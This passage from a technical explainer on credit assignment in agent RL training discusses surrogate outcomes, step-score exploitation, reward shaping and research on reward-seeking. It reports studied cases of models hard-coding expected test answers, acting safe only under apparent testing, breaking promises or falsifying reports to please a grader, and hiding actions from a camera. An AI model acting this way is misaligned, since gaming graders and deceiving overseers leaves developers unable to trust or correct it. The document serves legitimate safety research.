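The harm a confounded step score causes varies greatly with how it is used. One such score ignores the crash, like the critic in the coding example.

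When used as a baseline, this score can add noise but not bias, as long as it is computed only from what came before the action. Most step scorers take the step they are scoring as input, so the developer has to use the previous step's score.

Adding the same score to the final outcome as a reward can reverse the update. Using the debugger raises the success rate by 0.10 but lowers the score by 0.192, so if the score's weight is above about 0.52, training discourages using the debugger. An agent may also learn to raise the score without doing the task any better.

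Added reward avoids the bias if the developer rewards only the change in score from one state to the next and sets the score to zero when the run ends. If each action gets credit only for later rewards, these changes add up to the negative of the score before the action. The credit is then the final outcome minus that score, so the added reward works as a baseline.

Explaining a failure takes the most evidence, because the explanation concerns a single run and errors can't average out over many updates. *Causal Agent Replay* cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models identifying the decisive step on a standard benchmark. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labels assigned from reading a transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

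This can easily mislead, as their own analysis of an agent-safety benchmark shows. The malicious text reached the agent through a service's response in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure therefore doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

Replacing a step and rerunning the rest gives better evidence, but it needs a placebo like the one in *ReplayRCA*. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If the agent would succeed 20% of the time just by trying again, five replacements that make no difference would produce at least one success 67% of the time, and the method would count an irrelevant step as responsible.

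Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also require evidence that a restored run matches the original. One test used a fixed policy and tools that failed at random 20% of the time. Restored copies of the same saved state agreed with one another, but for 20 of the 24 states they differed from the original run. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final scores had matched even before the fix, so comparing only those scores would have missed the fault.

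## Proxy outcomes in drug trials and in agent training

The methods described so far estimate a decision's effect on the outcome Y. If Y is a proxy for something harder to measure, even a perfect estimate gives only the effect on the proxy. A heart trial that stopped two of its drugs in 1989 showed how much the two effects can differ.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. Doctors prescribed both drugs widely, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths.

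The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. They then randomized the patients whose extra beats had been suppressed to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991), Echt and colleagues reported the deaths over an average of ten months of follow-up.

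| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients whose extra beats they had suppressed. The usual explanation is that the drugs also slow electrical conduction through the heart, which can trigger a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

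Better credit assignment would not have helped. If an analyst had applied g-estimation to these patients' data with the number of extra beats as the final outcome, the method would have given each dose positive credit, and that credit would have been accurate for that outcome.

### When a proxy is good enough

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a substitute outcome has to satisfy. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate S must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome Y. The central condition is that, once we know S, the treatment A tells us nothing more about Y:

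P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

S must also predict Y, but that is not enough. The extra heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but among patients with equally few extra beats, those on the drugs died more often, so the condition failed.

In the coding example, whether the program crashes after the edit is a valid surrogate for final success when judging whether to read the code first. When the agent uses the debugger as it usually does, runs without a crash succeed 82% of the time and runs with a crash succeed 38% of the time, regardless of the agent's first action. Reading first lowers the crash rate by 40 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 44-point difference in success rates gives reading's true effect on the success rate, 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.176.

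Now suppose the agent edits immediately but also adds code that silences every error. The program never crashes, so the surrogate predicts a success rate of 82%, but 60% of the programs are still broken. Because the agent sees no crash, it uses the debugger on only a fifth of the broken programs, and they succeed 32% of the time instead of 38%. The overall success rate falls from 55.6% to 52%.

The crash is therefore a good surrogate for one action and a bad one for another. This is a particular problem in training, which searches for new actions that improve the measured outcome. A proxy that a developer checked on earlier runs may fail for an action the agent learns later.

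Checking Prentice's condition is also harder than it looks, because it requires comparing cases with the same value of a variable the treatment has affected. In the version of the example with hidden differences in task difficulty, reading first appears to reduce success by 0.05 within each state. An analyst would therefore reject the crash as a surrogate, even though reading first helps only by preventing crashes.

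### Step scores as rewards

A step score that a developer uses as a reward is a surrogate for the final outcome. Such surrogates are common because developers often can't check whether an intermediate step was right. Of 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed methods to address this difficulty.

Training usually adds up step scores, so that each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025), which introduced a method called PURE, found that this makes the scores easy to exploit. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to each step that looks sound and −0.8 to a clear mistake. A correct five-step solution totals 4.5, while a fifteen-step solution with one fatal mistake totals 11.8, because steps that restate the problem or announce a plan also look sound. In the paper's experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost immediately,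 and one result was a model that wrote out general thinking without solving the problem.

PURE replaces the sum with the minimum, on the reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step. For four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.9, the two rules assign credit as follows:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
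| 3 (mistake) | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The sum gives even the mistake positive credit because of the step that follows it. Using the minimum instead prevents padding from raising the total, but it also penalizes the two sound steps before the mistake, as whole-run credit would. The minimum therefore makes credit harder to game without making it more precise.

Cheng and colleagues report that the minimum rule matched the performance of training on verified answers with about 30% as many training steps. But an extra reasoning step can lower the minimum and never raise it, so the rule favors short answers, and models trained on the scorer alone eventually produced answers of a single step or an irrelevant phrase. The best model, which also used verified answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

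### Intermediate rewards that leave the goal alone

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when a developer can add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. It describes an earlier experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A coding agent that earns a bonus whenever a failing test starts to pass could similarly keep breaking and repairing the same function.

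The solution, potential-based shaping, is the one already mentioned for step scores, which is to pay only for changes in a state's score. The score of state s is called its potential, Φ(s). With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the bonuses in a run from s₀ to s₁ and on to the end add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(sₜ)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

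The intermediate potentials cancel, so if the developer sets Φ(end) to zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't affect. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. An agent that breaks a test and then repairs it gets no net bonus for doing so. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of bonus based on state transitions and actions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the developer doesn't know how the environment works.

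If Φ is a learned step score and the developer does not set its final value to zero, that value stays in the total reward, and the agent can increase its reward by ending in a state whose score is too high.

Shaping also has no effect on plain GRPO. All runs in a group start from the same state, so shaping changes each run's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can only help an algorithm that credits each action with just the rewards that follow it. In that case, shaping works as a baseline, as it did for step scores.

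### When the final outcome is the proxy

Shaping protects the final outcome from bad intermediate rewards, but the final outcome may itself be a poor guide. Hidden tests check some of what a user wants from a program, and a language model that grades an essay can be wrong about it. Let R be the grader's score, U the result the developer actually wants, and E = R − U the grader's error. Effects on averages add up, so for any action

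effect on R = effect on U + effect on E

Suppose an agent writes the tests' expected answers directly into a program, and this raises the chance of passing by 0.30 but lowers the chance that the program works by 0.10. The action's effect on the grader's error is the difference between these, 0.40. A perfect credit assignment method would give the action +0.30 and reinforce it. Noise in whole-run credit slows the learning of cheats as well as skills, so the agent would learn this cheat sooner with a less noisy method.

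*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests or manipulating an exposed score field. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

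#### Do models learn to pursue the grader?

A model may learn a trick for one kind of test, or it may learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that pursues the grader's approval acts identically to one that pursues the developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

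They solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

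A party with an opposing preference is essential. In early experiments with only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's favourite coding style might have been trying to please the user.

Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers used three harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law grew during training, while preferences among the other three changed much less.

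They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 runs per condition.

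| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

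Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

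This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what these models did, because the experimenters set the beliefs themselves. The evidence that outcome training caused the growing sensitivity is weaker. It comes from one training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, although the researchers checked this and found that it didn't adequately explain the results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. So reward-seeking doesn't seem to be an automatic result of training on checkable outcomes, and it isn't yet clear which differences between the two models matter.

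### Behaviour that earns reward and behaviour that accompanies it

A tendency that clearly grows during training may have earned reward itself, or it may only have occurred alongside something that did. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe both cases with an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 for natural selection.

Let s be the amount of some trait in a run, such as whether the agent used the debugger. Let ω be the run's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old runs is 1, so the change in the average trait is

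ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if the runs that contain it become more likely. (A second term covers traits whose measurement changes with the model, such as patterns in its internal activations.)

Under the equation, debugger use in the coding example can fall even though the debugger still helps in every state. If training makes the agent always read the code first and changes nothing else, runs in which it does so become twice as likely and the others disappear. Debugger use then falls from 44% to 32% of runs because fewer programs crash. The agent is still just as likely to use the debugger after a crash, but a developer who saw only the total might conclude that training had penalized debugging.

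Price's equation holds whatever caused the change. It doesn't show whether the trait led to the reward. Computing ω also requires the updated model, so the equation can't by itself predict which traits will spread.

Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows why the difference matters. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation tracked this change closely. The paper treats following hints as a hitchhiker, because the reward doesn't include it. But if hints are right 90% of the time and the model is bad at arithmetic, following them earns a lot of reward. The trait probably spread because it worked in training, and then failed when the hints were wrong.

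A developer has to intervene to tell the two cases apart, for example by restarting runs with and without the behaviour and comparing the rewards. If the behaviour does not change the expected reward, the expected policy-gradient update at that decision is zero, as the earlier analysis of whole-run rewards showed. The behaviour can still become more common in at least two ways.

Chance is one reason a habit can spread or disappear. Suppose an agent ends half of its runs with a cheerful remark that has no effect, and half of all runs succeed. In a group of eight runs, the update to this habit averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A useful habit that raises success by 0.10 gets an expected update of 0.025. Over many groups, the useful updates add up faster than the random ones, and the two totals are equal in size after about a hundred runs. By then the remark may have become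 noticeably more or less common. If it happens to appear in almost all runs or almost none, updates in either direction become small and it may stay that way. Biologists call this kind of random change drift. A developer can recognize it by repeating the training with different random seeds, since drift should go in different directions.

The other way is through shared parameters, and here more data doesn't help. A single parameter might control both whether the agent reads the code first and whether it apologizes at length, with the agent initially doing each half the time. If apologizing has no effect on success, the parameter's expected update is 0.044, the same as for reading first alone, so both habits spread together. If apologizing lowered success by 0.05, the update would still be 0.25 × (0.176 − 0.05) = 0.032. A mildly harmful habit can therefore spread in every training run if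 the model can't easily learn the useful one separately.

#### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues want to measure such pressures. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

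If a hundred environments get equal shares of the training, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in 1% of the runs, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of them. *Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

If this is right, training on a wider range of tasks, a common remedy for narrow shortcuts, could encourage the general shortcut. Højmark and colleagues' results fit this prediction but don't test it, because the researchers didn't vary the diversity of the training.

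### Withholding credit for later consequences

Some ways of exploiting a grader take several steps, and an agent learns them only if the early steps get credit for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to withhold that credit. In ordinary training, the credit for a step includes all later rewards. MONA keeps the step's immediate reward but replaces the later ones with a score from an overseer, who judges in advance whether the step seems a good idea for the long run.

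In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. This credit assignment was accurate. If code passes weak tests 95% of the time and thorough tests 60% of the time, writing weak tests raises the reward by 35 percentage points. With MONA, the passing rate never counted towards the step that wrote the tests, and the model didn't learn to write easy tests.

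Two other experiments had similar results. In one, an early step could pass on a loan applicant's nationality in disguised form for a later step to use. In the other, a simulated robot could block a camera to hide that it was moving more boxes than it should. Agents given ordinary training learned these strategies and earned more of the flawed reward than agents trained with MONA, which avoided them.

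Under MONA, the overseer has to judge each step before its consequences are known. If the overseer waits to see whether the tests pass and then approves whatever worked, steps again get credit for later outcomes, which MONA had removed. MONA also does not protect against tricks that take a single step, such as an action that looks good to the overseer but isn't.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn from results what the overseer doesn't already know. In the coding example, reading the code first has no immediate reward. If the overseer rates it the same as editing at once, a MONA agent has no reason to prefer it and misses the 17.6 percentage points it would eventually have gained with whole-run credit. The loss is small where people can recognize a good step, and larger where the best early moves look pointless or strange to the overseer. An overseer would also find it hardest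 to tell a brilliant plan from an exploit in those harder-to-judge tasks.
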